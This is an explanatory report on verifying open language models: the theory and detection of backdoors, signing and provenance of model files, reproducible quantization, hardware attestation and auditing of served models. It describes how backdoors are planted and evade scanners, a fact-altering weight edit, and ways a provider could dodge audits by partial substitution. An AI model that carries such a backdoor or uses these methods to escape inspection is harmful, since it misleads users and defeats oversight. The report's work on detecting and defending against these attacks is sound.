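*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that, for at least some models, no inspection of the weights, however thorough, can find every backdoor. Its two main results are based on different assumptions about what the inspector can see.

One kind of backdoor is designed to escape an inspector who can only send inputs to the model and read its answers. The attacker adds a check for a digital signature hidden in the input. If the signature is valid, the model gives the answer the attacker wants, and otherwise it behaves as before. Only the holder of the secret key can produce a valid signature, so nobody else can, in any reasonable time, find an input that reveals the backdoor. This works for any model, provided that secure digital signatures exist. But someone who can open the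 file may be able to see the added check, much as an analyst can spot a graph backdoor.

The other result is more surprising, because the inspector gets the architecture, the weights and the training data. It applies to a simpler kind of model that learns from "random features". Part of the model is a set of random numbers that never change, and training adjusts only what comes after them. The attacker uses the prescribed training method and data but draws the random numbers from a distribution with a secret pattern. To tell these numbers from ordinary random ones, the inspector would have to solve a problem that cryptographers believe nobody can solve efficiently.

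Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible". This means that no efficient method can detect every backdoor, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that a backdoor made with a cruder method will be hard to detect.

The theorem about full access also doesn't cover large language models, because its proof depends on random numbers that stay fixed, and these models learn nearly all their weights from data. The theorem leaves open whether someone could hide a backdoor equally well in a language model from an inspector who has the weights.

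Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves something more encouraging about a weaker attacker, one who can influence training only through the labels on poisoned examples. Let S be the attacker's examples, each labeled as containing the trigger or not. Training on S produces a model, and B checks whether that model misbehaves on an input x. Then

h(x) = B(Train(S), x)

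is itself a program for recognizing the trigger. A defender with as many labeled examples as the attacker can run the same training and get an equally good recognizer. If the trigger is too hard for the defender to learn, it's also too hard for the attacker to teach the model. In Kaneko's experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, no backdoor both worked for the attacker and stayed hidden from a defender with enough examples.

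This does little to help someone who has just downloaded a suspicious file. The defender needs examples of inputs that trigger the backdoor, and usually has none until an attack has been discovered. More importantly, the proof does not cover attackers who tamper with the randomness of training or edit the weights directly, and anyone tampering with a model file can do the latter. Kaneko cites a 2024 construction by Draguns and colleagues that writes a cryptographic check directly into the weights.

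### Scanning a model for backdoors

Theory doesn't settle the matter for language models, so the best evidence comes from tests of actual detectors. The US intelligence research agency IARPA ran a program on this, TrojAI, for several years. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main approaches. Looking for statistical oddities in the weights is fast and works best on small models when clean ones are available for comparison, but the signs of a backdoor get lost in large models. Searching for the trigger takes much more computing but was arguably more successful. Even so, the report says that language models make the traditional methods obsolete.

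That verdict is hard to reconcile with the results of BAIT, a scanner that achieved a perfect score in the program's own language model round. BAIT, by Shen, Cheng and colleagues, searches for the attacker's reply instead of the trigger. It tries every token in the vocabulary as the first token of a reply. In a backdoored model, the right first token tends to produce the rest of the attacker's text whatever the prompt was, whereas a clean model's continuation depends on the prompt. On 153 models, BAIT had an average ROC-AUC of 0.98, which means that a backdoored model got a higher score than a clean one about 98% of the time. Older methods, adapted for the purpose, scored 0.61, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

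BAIT is mainly for backdoors that always produce the same text. Reese and colleagues are worried about subtler ones, triggered by abstract ideas or the course of a conversation, so both assessments can be right.

In February 2026 Microsoft published a scanner that does recover triggers. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, noticed that backdoored models tend to memorize the poisoned examples that taught them the backdoor. If the scanner gives a model only the marker that comes just before a user's message, the model often writes out one of those examples, trigger included. The scanner does this 510 times with different settings and collects the strings that keep coming up. It then tries them as triggers and looks for three signs:

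- The model processes the string almost separately from the rest of the prompt.
- Its replies become less varied.
- Its replies differ sharply from the normal ones.

An approximate trigger can often activate the backdoor. In the smallest model tested, just one of the trigger's five tokens activated it about half the time.

The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors with a fixed reply and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also caught five of six models that wrote insecure code on command, which are harder to detect because their output varies. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that BAIT did worse on their models. In one group of Llama models, for example, it caught 76.9%, while their scanner caught 83.3%. That gap may be partly an artifact, because the group had 12 backdoored models but 76.9% is 10 out of 13, so BAIT's figure seems to include an extra model.

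Other methods need a clean starting point for comparison. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) examines how fine-tuning changed a model's weights. *Watch the Weights* (2025) uses these changes to monitor a running model and flag unusual prompts. *LoRAScan* (2026) rejects suspicious prompts to models with adapters, which are small sets of extra weights added to customize a model. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) needs no access to the weights and instead feeds a model's replies back to it as prompts, which may produce the trigger by chance.

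| Method | Caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues, fixed replies | 36 of 41 models | 0 of 13 models |
| Tanveer | 4 of 5 models | 0 of 17 models, but it called all 17 "suspicious" |
| *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* | Every backdoored model in a run with 50 suspects | 0 of 6 models |
| *Watch the Weights* | 93% to 100% of uses of the backdoor | Under 1% of prompts |
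| *LoRAScan* | 98.5% of backdoor prompts | 3.4% of clean prompts |
| Output-to-input loops | A trigger in 2.2% of attempts | 0.17% of attempts |

Each attempt takes few resources, so a tester can make hundreds, which can offset the seemingly poor result in the last row. However, the method found nothing on one of the six models.

### How far to trust a result

Most of these false-alarm figures come from very few clean models. A scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in five would still check 13 in a row without a false alarm about 5% of the time, so Microsoft's result doesn't establish a low rate. Even a 1% rate would mean over 30,000 false alarms on a hub the size of Hugging Face.

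Tanveer's scanner was correct every time it labeled a model "backdoored", but it labeled one backdoored model and every clean model "suspicious". Because it never cleared a clean model, Tanveer presents it as a tool for investigating models, not for approving them.

Rates can also change when the clean models change. The method in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* had a good record at first, but all of its clean models came from the same training recipe. When the researchers trained six new clean models at a quarter of the usual learning rate, the method flagged two of them. They fixed this by accounting for the overall size of each model's changes, but their threshold for Qwen models still rests on a single clean model. *Lazare, veni foras* (2026) reports that both AI auditors and a trained classifier can recognize the paper's own weight edits without a clean copy. The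 test used 35 edited and 31 clean models. The edited ones all came from three base models and one method of attack, so the test gives little idea of how either detector would do against another method.

A scanner may find a phrase or pattern that makes a model misbehave even though nobody put it there. Reese and colleagues found that models can develop these "natural trojans" when they learn a bad shortcut, such as associating cows with grass. The user has good reason to avoid the model whether or not someone planted the trigger, but can't conclude from the scan that someone tampered with it.

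Triggers that depend on meaning are a bigger gap. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea behind Microsoft's scanner on a model whose trigger was an obsessive interest in a fictional series such as Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts that the model produced without a prompt was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have triggered it. This tested only the scanner's first step, but the later steps depend on what it finds. In a forum post, Qin, Hua and colleagues described trying to work out such triggers when they already knew the bad behavior. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

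It may be easier to detect a backdoor as it activates. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites work in which simple classifiers did this from a model's internal activity, with a ROC-AUC above 0.99 and without knowing the trigger. Researchers had built these models for the purpose, and the paper cautions that an attacker who trained a backdoor against a known classifier might evade it.

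An edit like Mithril's has no separate trigger phrase, only a question that the model gets wrong, and the wrong answer looks like any other sentence. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) notes that searching for a trigger can't work on poisoned models that misbehave without one. BAIT and Microsoft's scanner look for something that takes over the model's replies to unrelated prompts, which the Gagarin edit doesn't do. Subtracting the developer's weights from the suspect ones would reveal the edit in minutes, if the user can get a genuine copy in the same format.

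## Hashes, signatures and provenance records

A user can check whether a file matches the developer's by comparing digests, without having a second copy of the file. A digest made with the common SHA-256 method is 64 characters long, however large the file. No one is publicly known to have found two different files with the same SHA-256 digest, so if the digests match, the files are identical.

The check is only as reliable as the reference digest. Nesbitt (2026), in *Signing is for the bad days*, points out that a stored digest shows that the bytes haven't changed since someone stored it, but not that they were correct to begin with. A digest copied from the download page is little better if an attacker controls that page. A digital signature ties the digest to a key that the attacker doesn't have.

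### One changed template in a package of three files

Suppose a package contains the weights, config.json and a chat template. The developer writes a manifest, a list of the files with their digests, and signs it with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the key's holder signed exactly this list. An attacker at the hub then adds a hidden instruction to the template and leaves the other two files unchanged.

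| Check | Manifest lists only the weights | Manifest lists all three files |
|---|---|---|
| Signature on the manifest | Passes | Passes |
| Digest of the weights | Passes | Passes |
| Digest of config.json | Nothing to compare | Passes |
| Digest of the chat template | Nothing to compare | **Fails** |
| Result | User accepts the altered package | User rejects it |

With the full manifest, the attacker could try to hide the change by adding the new template's digest to the list. The template would then match its listed digest, but the signature check would fail because the developer signed the old list. If the attacker signed the new list with a different key, every check in the table would pass, and the user would notice only by checking whose key it was. The attacker could also delete the signature, which works against any software that accepts unsigned models.

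Adding a fourth file, such as a Python script, changes none of the three digests. The checking software therefore has to reject files that aren't on the list.

Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026) write in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* that developers often sign or hash model binaries but leave templates and configuration files weakly protected. GGUF avoids this problem if the digest covers the whole file, because the file contains the template.

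### The OpenSSF format

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, has a standard way to sign a whole package. Engineers from Google, NVIDIA and HiddenLayer led the work. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the signing tool's first stable version on April 4, 2025. OpenSSF later published the tool's file format as a specification, OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS).

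According to *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, by Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, an OMS signature contains a list of all the files in the package with their digests, optional notes, and one signature over the whole list. It works with any model format and can also cover datasets. The signature is a separate file, so the developer doesn't have to change or repackage the model. According to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore*, the model-signing tool supports two digest methods, SHA-256 and BLAKE2, and can hash large files in pieces.

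The developer can sign with any of several kinds of key, but the user always needs the model, the signature file and something that identifies the right signer.

| Method | What the signer uses | What else the user needs |
|---|---|---|
| Plain key pair | A private key that the signer has to protect | The signer's public key |
| Certificate | A private key and a certificate naming its owner | A certificate that the user already trusts |
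| Sigstore | An existing login, such as a company account | The expected identity and the login provider |

A signer can also keep the private key in a hardware device, according to the tool's package page, *model-signing 1.1.1*.

A program has to check that a particular person or organization signed a model, not just that the model is signed, because anyone can sign anything. The user has to learn who the signer should be from somewhere other than the package.

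### Signing with Sigstore

OpenSSF's tool uses Sigstore by default. Sigstore is a free signing service that spares developers from guarding a private key for years. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes the process:

1. The developer, or the program that trains the model, logs in and gets a token proving its identity.
2. Sigstore checks the token and issues a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model.
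3. The signer signs the manifest. The signature and certificate go into a transparency log, a public record that anyone can read and nobody can quietly edit.
4. The signer uploads the model with the certificate and a proof that the log contains the entry.
5. The hub or the user checks all of this, which still works after the certificate has expired.

A rogue insider with access to the company's signing identity can still sign and release models as the company, although Sigstore says the log prevents this. The log makes the signature public, so the company can discover it if someone there is watching.

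Google similarly claims that the log ensures every user gets the same model. An attacker with a stolen identity could validly sign two versions and send them to different people. The log helps because the real developer could see both entries and would recognize that one was false.

The signing service can also have flaws. Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048* describes one in Sigstore that turned a single stolen login token into permanent signing access, which short-lived certificates are supposed to prevent.

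### Who signs models in late 2026

NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalog since March 2025. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* calls the company the first major model hub to do so. Signed models have a badge on the website, and users can verify them with OpenSSF's tool and NVIDIA's public certificate.

In one of the article's examples, Meta's Llama 3.1 is signed by NVIDIA, so the signature shows that NVIDIA published these files but doesn't show that they match what Meta released. Users following the instructions also download the certificate from NVIDIA's server. Someone who fetches the model, signature and certificate together gets little protection if an intruder controls that site. A certificate saved earlier or obtained another way would be a better reference.

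Google's hub Kaggle tried signing each model itself when the author uploads it, using the author's Kaggle identity. Authors keep their usual upload tools, and the hub checks the signature and displays the result. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) says that OMS is integrated into Kaggle but also calls the work an experiment and a prototype, so it is weak evidence that Kaggle now signs models routinely.

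Hugging Face, where most people get open models, lets uploaders sign their commits with GPG, a long-established signing program. According to *Signing commits with GPG*, Git alone doesn't verify the author's name, so anyone can commit under someone else's. A signed commit gets a "Verified" badge if the signature matches a key in the uploader's account. Because a Git commit records the state of the whole repository, the signature covers the template and settings as well as the weights. But signing is optional, and an intruder who took over the account could add their own key and get the badge too.

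In June 2026 Hugging Face also introduced trusted publishing, according to its *Changelog*. An automated build system can now upload a model by proving its identity, instead of using a stored access token that could be stolen. This makes it harder to upload under someone else's name, but it doesn't give the user a signature to check.

Hugging Face doesn't appear to verify or display OMS signatures, and its documented signing option is still GPG. Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and the other leading open-weight developers don't appear to publish OMS signatures for their main releases either. This is hard to confirm, because a developer could add a signature file to a repository without announcing it, though a signature that few people know about would protect few users.

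This could change, because a company that already signs its own models may soon own the largest hub. In September, Huang (2026) announced in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* that NVIDIA had agreed to buy the site for about $12.9 billion.

After the break-in of July 2026, users had to rely on Hugging Face's word that the models were unaltered. If developers had signed their packages with keys kept outside the hub, users could have checked this themselves.

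Signatures are also of little use if nobody checks them. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), a study of how servers fetch models, finds that checking signatures at download is still a manual step. One tool, which Red Hat includes in a product, can verify an OMS signature before a model server starts, but only for deployments that an administrator has labeled for checking.

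### What a valid signature leaves open

A signature shows only who vouched for a model's bytes. It would still be valid if the developer were dishonest or had trained the model on data that someone else poisoned. Google recommends signing a model during training and verifying it before every use, and says this guarantees that users can trust the model if the training infrastructure isn't compromised. That claim is too strong, because either problem can occur on uncompromised infrastructure.

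NVIDIA signs models just before publication, after training, optimization and packaging, so any change an insider makes during those stages goes into the manifest as part of the official model.

An attacker may also get a genuine signature by taking over the process that makes it. Nesbitt (2026) notes in *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* that when a registry signs uploads itself, a release pushed with a stolen token gets the same signature as a legitimate one. A hub that signs at upload, as Kaggle did in its experiment, has the same weakness.

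A provenance attestation is a more detailed signed statement of where a file came from, such as the source code and build process. Ultralytics, the company behind several popular YOLO image-recognition models, was already publishing attestations for its Python software when attackers compromised it in December 2024. The first malicious releases came out of the company's real release process, so their attestations were valid. The attackers uploaded a later batch with a leaked token, and those releases had no attestations. The attestations helped investigators work out how each batch had been published, but they didn't stop the first releases.

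A signature doesn't stop people from confusing similar names either. Mithril Security could have signed its edited GPT-J with an identity for "EleuterAI", and the signature would have been valid for that misspelled name.

An old package's signature still verifies after the developer fixes a flawed template or withdraws the model, so someone who controls a mirror can keep serving that package. The Update Framework, a design for secure software updates, addresses this with signed statements of the current version that expire. An ordinary signature over a model's files doesn't include such a statement.

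### Taking over an abandoned name

Most software identifies a model on Hugging Face by its author's account and the model's name. In 2025 Unit 42, the threat research team at Palo Alto Networks, showed that when an organization deletes its account, anyone can register the account name and upload a model with the same name as the original. Programs that still request the model by name will then download the new owner's version.

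If the original model disappears before an attacker registers the old account name, the program fails and somebody will probably investigate. The risk is greater when a company transfers its models to a new account and then deletes the old one. Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name to the new location, so the program keeps working and nobody has a reason to update the code. Once an attacker registers the old name and uploads a model there, the redirect stops and the same requests return the attacker's files.

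Unit 42 found such models in the catalogs of Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. For each service, the researchers registered an abandoned name, uploaded a model containing a reverse shell and deployed it, which gave them access to the machine running the model. On Vertex AI, the model ran in a dedicated container with limited access to the rest of Google's cloud. They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to models whose names anyone could claim.

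Unit 42 told Google about the problem in February 2025, and Google began scanning every day for models with missing owners and blocking their deployment. Unit 42 warned that the problem remained for anyone who fetches models by name alone. It recommends specifying an exact commit, which the attacker's new repository wouldn't contain, or keeping a checked copy in storage the user controls.

A signature would stop this attack if the user checked it against the original developer's key. It might not if the hub signed uploads under the account name, because the name's new owner could get a signature with the same name on it. The hub would also need to include a permanent account number in the signature. npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, has had a related problem. According to Nesbitt, it tied publishing permissions to a repository's name instead of its ID.

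### Why the signature stops at conversion

A signature covers only the exact bytes that were hashed for its manifest, so it does not cover the converted copies that many people run. Converting a model to another format writes the same numbers in a different layout, which changes the digest. Quantization, fine-tuning and merging (combining the weights of several models) change the numbers themselves.

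Hugging Face lets users filter for each kind of derived model, and since May 2026 they can also choose to see only base models. This helps people find the original, but a repository's statement of its base model does not prove that its weights came from that model.

Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, write the quantized file Q as the result of a process T:

Q = T(W, θ, C, M; E)

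- W is the full-precision weights.
- θ is the recipe, which sets how many bits each tensor gets.
- C is an optional calibration file that records which weights matter most.
- M is everything else in the package, such as the tokenizer and chat template.
- E is the environment: the version of the quantization software, how someone compiled it and the type of processor.

The developer's signature covers the original weights, W, but not the quantized file the user runs, Q. Whoever quantized the weights could sign Q, but they could do so even if they had tampered with it. To link Q to W, the user needs evidence about T, the conversion that produced Q.

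A signed build record is one kind of evidence that a converted file came from the developer's original. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) says that under SLSA, a widely used framework for software, such a record contains who ran the build, the instructions and settings, the environment, and the digests of all inputs. A user could match the input digest to the developer's signed manifest and the output digest to the downloaded file. The user would still have to trust whoever ran the conversion. If an attacker had taken over Hugging Face's old conversion service, which HiddenLayer showed was possible, the service could have signed a false record.

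### Repeating the conversion

A stronger check is to repeat the conversion and compare the results. Software projects have done this for years. Liu and Tsai cite tests in which over 96% of the packages in one release of the Linux distribution Debian came out identical when rebuilt.

A survey of the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026 found that 198 contained a usable model file. None of the 198 recorded the full build environment. Nineteen listed the version of llama.cpp, the usual quantization software, but none listed the compiler or processor type. GGUF has no field for this information, so the result was partly inevitable. The full-precision weights and any calibration file were available for up to 148 of the 198.

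The files can still be reproducible when records are missing. Liu and Tsai tried to recreate two quantized files from each of four repositories by the same publisher, one in 4-bit Q4_K_M and one in the simpler 8-bit Q8_0.

| Information used | Q4_K_M files reproduced | Q8_0 files reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Only what the model's page provided | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Plus the exact recipe and one compiler setting, on an Intel-type processor | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
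| The same, on an ARM processor | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |

The recipe was missing because "Q4_K_M" is only a general label, and the publisher had given some tensors more bits than usual. Liu and Tsai could read the actual choices from the finished file.

The compiler setting controls how the processor calculates a × b + c. The processor can round after the multiplication and again after the addition, or do both operations together and round once. The results differ only slightly, but Q4_K_M stores weights in small blocks, each with its own scale, and the software tries several scales and keeps the best. When two scales are almost equally good, a rounding difference can change which one it picks, and therefore the stored numbers.

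In a separate test, turning off the combined operation made the output identical on both processor types for all four quantization types. It made the model's text predictions 0.06% worse, which is within the margin of error. But llama.cpp left the operation on by default, and a proposal to change that was still open in September 2026.

Among the remaining failures, the unmatched Q4_K_M file came from an older version of llama.cpp that adapts to the processor it runs on. The two Q8_0 failures on ARM involved different encodings of zero, so the bytes differed but the weights had the same values.

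The calibration file was harder to reproduce. Liu and Tsai recomputed one from the same text and got values that typically differed from the original's by about 0.006%. Using the recomputed file changed 141 of the model's 335 tensors. A publisher who wants others to check the result therefore has to supply the original calibration file.

These results are encouraging for one careful publisher, but they don't show how many of the other repositories this method would work for. The comparison also covered only the tensors, because the quantization software writes a local file path into the metadata, which would make whole-file digests differ. The metadata also contains the chat template, so anyone using this method has to check the template separately.

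Liu and Tsai propose that quantizers sign a manifest of all five inputs. Independent volunteers would repeat the conversion and publish the results in a transparency log, where ordinary users could look up a file. The volunteers would need to rebuild the whole file, because random checks could miss a small change. If they checked k randomly chosen blocks out of N and an attacker had altered m of them, they would have at most a km/N chance of detecting the change. If one block in a file of a million were altered, checking 10,000 blocks would give a 1% chance.

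Even a perfect match shows only that the conversion was faithful, so this check can't catch a full-precision model prepared to misbehave after quantization. It also can't catch a harmful calibration file, since the manifest identifies the file but doesn't show that it is benign.

Merging should be easier to reproduce than fine-tuning. It is usually simple arithmetic on published weights, so someone with the recipe and the original models can repeat it. Fine-tuning requires the training data and far more computing, and graphics processors often give slightly different results between runs. For a fine-tuned model, a signed build record is usually more realistic than reproducing the model, but the user still has to trust the signer unless attestation from the training hardware supports the record.

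## Verifying the model that is running

A signature check shows that the files were right when the check ran. Users may get answers weeks later from a copy in a graphics processor's memory, and the data can change at several points in between. Someone who controls the server's storage can swap a file after the check, so Tinfoil (2026), a company that runs open models on protected servers, doesn't rely on signed files alone. Code that runs during loading can edit the weights, as Sleepy Pickle did. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) cites that attack in support of Apple's view that it is hard to show outsiders what a cloud AI service is running. Memory faults can also alter the weights after loading.

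A person who uses the model over the internet can't check any of this, because they receive only text. The operator may also have swapped the model on purpose, since a quantized copy costs less to run. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes how a provider could bill for one model and serve another. To verify the model, the user needs either a signed statement from the server's hardware or a way to recognize the model from its answers.

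### From a published digest to the first prompt

The signed statement, called an attestation, comes from a processor that can run a protected environment. The processor encrypts this environment's memory and isolates it from everything else on the server, including the operator's administrative software.

According to Tinfoil's documentation, before starting a server the company takes one exact commit of a model from Hugging Face and packs the files into a read-only disk image. It splits the image into 4 KB blocks and computes a 32-byte digest of each. It then computes a digest of each group of 128 digests, and repeats this until only one digest, the root hash, is left. A 140 GB model has about 34 million blocks, so this takes four rounds. Storing the digests makes the image only 0.8% larger.

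According to Tinfoil, the rest works like this:

1. The company writes the root hash into a public configuration file. It also publishes the measurement that a server with this configuration should produce, in the same kind of transparency log that Sigstore uses for signatures.
2. The server starts a protected environment. The processor hashes the firmware, the core of the operating system and its startup settings, which include a digest of the configuration file.
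3. The startup software checks the configuration file against that digest. It also checks that each NVIDIA graphics processor is in its own protected mode, and stops if one is not.
4. The model server reads the weights from disk. The operating system hashes every block on the way and compares the result with the root hash.
5. The processor signs its measurements. The signed report also covers a public key that the server will use for encrypted connections.
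6. The user's software checks the signature against the processor maker's certificate and compares the measurements with the published ones. It then confirms that the connection uses the key from the report, and only after that does it send the prompt.

The processor measures a digest of the configuration file rather than the weights, because the weights load after the environment has started. The digest fixes the root hash, which fixes every block. If someone changes one weight on the disk, its block no longer matches and the model server gets a read error. If they also put a new root hash in the configuration file, the processor's measurement changes and the user's software does not connect.

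The check on the connection key in step 6 is easy to overlook. Without it, an attacker could forward a genuine report from an untampered server while processing the prompts on a different machine.

In practice, a request passes through two protected machines, a router and the server that runs the model. The user's software checks the router, and the router checks the server. For a public model, anyone can download the same commit, repeat the packing and check whether the root hash matches. The image includes the model's configuration files, so this comparison should also detect an edited chat template. For a private model, users can confirm only that they get the same model each time.

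A research design, *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026), is more direct. It hashes the weights once at startup and signs the result together with a nonce, a number used only once, so that nobody can pass off an old report as a new one:

σ = Sign(Hash(weights), nonce)

These measures add modest overhead. Tinfoil measured about 80% longer loading times from a fast drive, but a server normally loads its model once and then runs at full speed. Packing Kimi K2, at 554 GB, took 13 minutes and 25 seconds. Protecting the graphics processor also slows the system, because the hardware has to encrypt data moving between it and the main processor. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) puts this overhead at under 7% for a Llama model with 8 billion weights and near zero for one with 70 billion.

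### What the report leaves out

An attestation describes how a server started. If the approved software has a security flaw, an attacker can exploit it later and the measurements will still match. Tinfoil's check on the weights also ends when they reach the graphics processor's memory.

According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), the evidence depends on how well the maker built the protected environment, how current the list of approved measurements is, and how far one trusts the maker's signing system. A similar system from the AI company Cohere also leaves some judgment to the user. According to its documentation, a server whose firmware lacks the latest security fixes gets a warning rather than a failure, and customers have to read the advisories to decide whether that is acceptable.

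Apple and Google run much larger systems of this kind for their phones, and both built them mainly to keep users' data private. In *Private Cloud Compute*, its 2024 introduction to its system, Apple promises to publish measurements of all code that runs on the servers. A user's device encrypts its request so that only servers with a published measurement can read it. Model files get the same integrity protection as code, but Apple doesn't say in the introduction that the measurement identifies the weights. Outside researchers can run the server software on a Mac, though Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* says they do so with demonstration models.

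Google's Private AI Compute relies on Google's own systems to check the server, instead of having the phone compare measurements. Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025) reviewed it for the security firm NCC Group, at Google's request, in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*. The phone encrypts its request to a key that Google holds, and Borg Prime, one of Google's central systems, checks the server's attestation before Google's key store will decrypt anything.

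| System | Who compares the measurement | Does it identify the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Tinfoil | The user's software checks the router, which checks the model server | Yes, through the root hash |
| Apple, Private Cloud Compute | The user's device | It covers all code; the 2024 description doesn't say whether it covers weights |
| Google, Private AI Compute (2025) | Google | Google publishes digests of its programs; the review mentions none for weights |

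Of the three designs, Tinfoil's therefore makes it clearest which model answered. Tinfoil serves open models, so it has no reason to keep their weights secret. Apple and Google could publish a digest without revealing the model, but an outsider would have no original to compare it with.

### Audits and attacks

Ten NCC Group consultants spent a total of 100 person-days on the review. They reported eleven findings, three of medium risk and none higher. Two of the three could let an attacker exhaust a server's memory, and the third could help someone at Google work out from timing who had sent a request. None of the findings concerns the weights. The review also excluded the AMD-based platform that provides some of the protected environments, so it isn't evidence about the hardware.

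Anderson and colleagues noticed that some configuration files missing from Google's log might affect security. They also found that only Google and auditors it gave internal access could check whether the running programs were the approved ones. Google said it planned to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence. Even so, the review concludes that Google as an organization could always bypass the protection because it builds the chips that run the models. The design is meant to stop a rogue employee and would make it harder for one to swap the serving software, but users still have to trust Google about which model is running.

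Ernst & Young examined Apple's own statement about the controls on the system that provisions its servers, for the year to April 2026 (Apple's *Management’s Report of Its Assertions on the Effectiveness of Its Controls* (2026)). The examination covered how Apple manages the servers but did not test which model they run.

All these designs fail if somebody extracts a processor's signing key, because that person can then sign a report for any software and any weights. A commenter quoted by InfoQ (2025) pointed out that researchers have published attacks on protected environments, and added that the manufacturer holds the keys and could share access. Such attacks are generally easier with physical access to the machine, which the operator has.

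In 2026 Apple began running some of its workloads on Google's servers with Intel and NVIDIA processors. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says the company does not rely on the protected environments alone to stop attacks from elsewhere on the same server. For parts that could leak user data, Apple requires attestations that rest on at least two independent manufacturers, so that one stolen key should not be enough to forge them. It also keeps a permanent record of every server in the system.

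### Recognizing a model by its answers

Most providers offer no attestation, so researchers have looked for tests that need only the model's answers. The obvious test is to run a benchmark and compare the score with the published figure. This can miss a substituted model, because a mildly quantized model scores almost the same as the original, and a dishonest provider could recognize the benchmark's questions and send them to the genuine model.

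*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) compares the provider's model with a trusted copy, using prompts that look like ordinary traffic. For each prompt, the auditor gets one reply from the provider and many from the trusted copy, ranks them all with a scoring rule, and records the rank of the provider's reply. If the models are the same, every rank is equally likely, so the ranks should spread out evenly over many prompts. A tendency to rank near the top or bottom suggests that the provider is running a different model.

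A provider can make this much harder by substituting only some of the time. Let P be the distribution of the genuine model's replies, Q that of the substitute, and q the share of requests that go to the substitute. The auditor then sees

(1 − q)P + qQ = P + q(Q − P)

so the difference from P shrinks in proportion to q. The number of queries a statistical test needs grows roughly with 1/q². Substituting one request in ten would therefore make the auditor send about a hundred times as many.

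Such a test measures average behavior. It is suited to catching a provider that substitutes a cheaper model to save money, because the savings depend on using that model often. A backdoor triggered by a rare phrase makes almost no difference to the average, so a model containing one would pass the test.

### Why two honest machines disagree

An auditor who repeats a request on a trusted copy of the model may not get exactly the same reply. Language models normally choose each token partly at random, using random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. A provider could disclose the seed, but *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) notes that repeated runs with the same seed often differ anyway.

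The cause is rounding. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. Adding from the left gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again after rounding. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and the total of 100.8 rounds to 101. Graphics processors keep more digits but add thousands of numbers at a time. The order can depend on the type of processor and on how many other users' requests the server is handling.

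The rounding differences are tiny and usually harmless. Occasionally, though, two tokens are almost equally likely, and rounding determines which one the model chooses. Later tokens depend on that choice, so the two replies can be completely different from that point on.

To remove the variation, Liu and Tsai point to calculation routines that give identical results however many requests a server handles together, which the serving program SGLang has adopted. *LLM-42* (2026) instead lets the server generate text normally, then replays short stretches under fixed conditions. If a token differs, the server goes back and corrects it before the user sees it. Either approach makes exact comparison more realistic, but the provider has to agree to use it.

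### Recomputing a sample

*DiFR* (2025) accepts the variation and measures it. The auditor runs a trusted copy of the model over the provider's reply and computes, at each position, which token the copy would have chosen with the same seed and the same preceding text. Because the copy follows the provider's text instead of generating its own reply, one disagreement doesn't affect later comparisons. An honest provider's tokens nearly always match, and the exceptions occur where the top candidates have nearly equal scores. A quantized model's tokens differ more often and by larger score margins.

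The method could tell a model quantized to 4 bits from the original almost perfectly, with a ROC-AUC above 0.999, after at most 300 tokens of output. The provider only has to share the seed. A variant that also uses numbers from inside the model needed just two tokens and sent 25% to 75% less data than earlier methods of that kind, but the provider must also supply those numbers.

Checking is also faster than generating, because a model can read a whole text at once but has to write it one token at a time. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* gives a typical speed advantage of 3 to 10 times. Rechecking every reply would take roughly 10% to 33% of the time spent generating them all, and rechecking 1% of replies would take at most about a third of a percent.

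These are good results for catching quantization, which alters nearly every weight and so leaves traces in nearly every reply. They don't establish the same accuracy for an edit like Mithril Security's, which changed one fact about the moon landing. On other subjects, the edited model's numbers might differ from the original's by less than the differences caused by rounding. The edit should show up clearly if the auditor happens to recheck a reply about the landing, because the genuine model would give "Yuri Gagarin" a very low probability.

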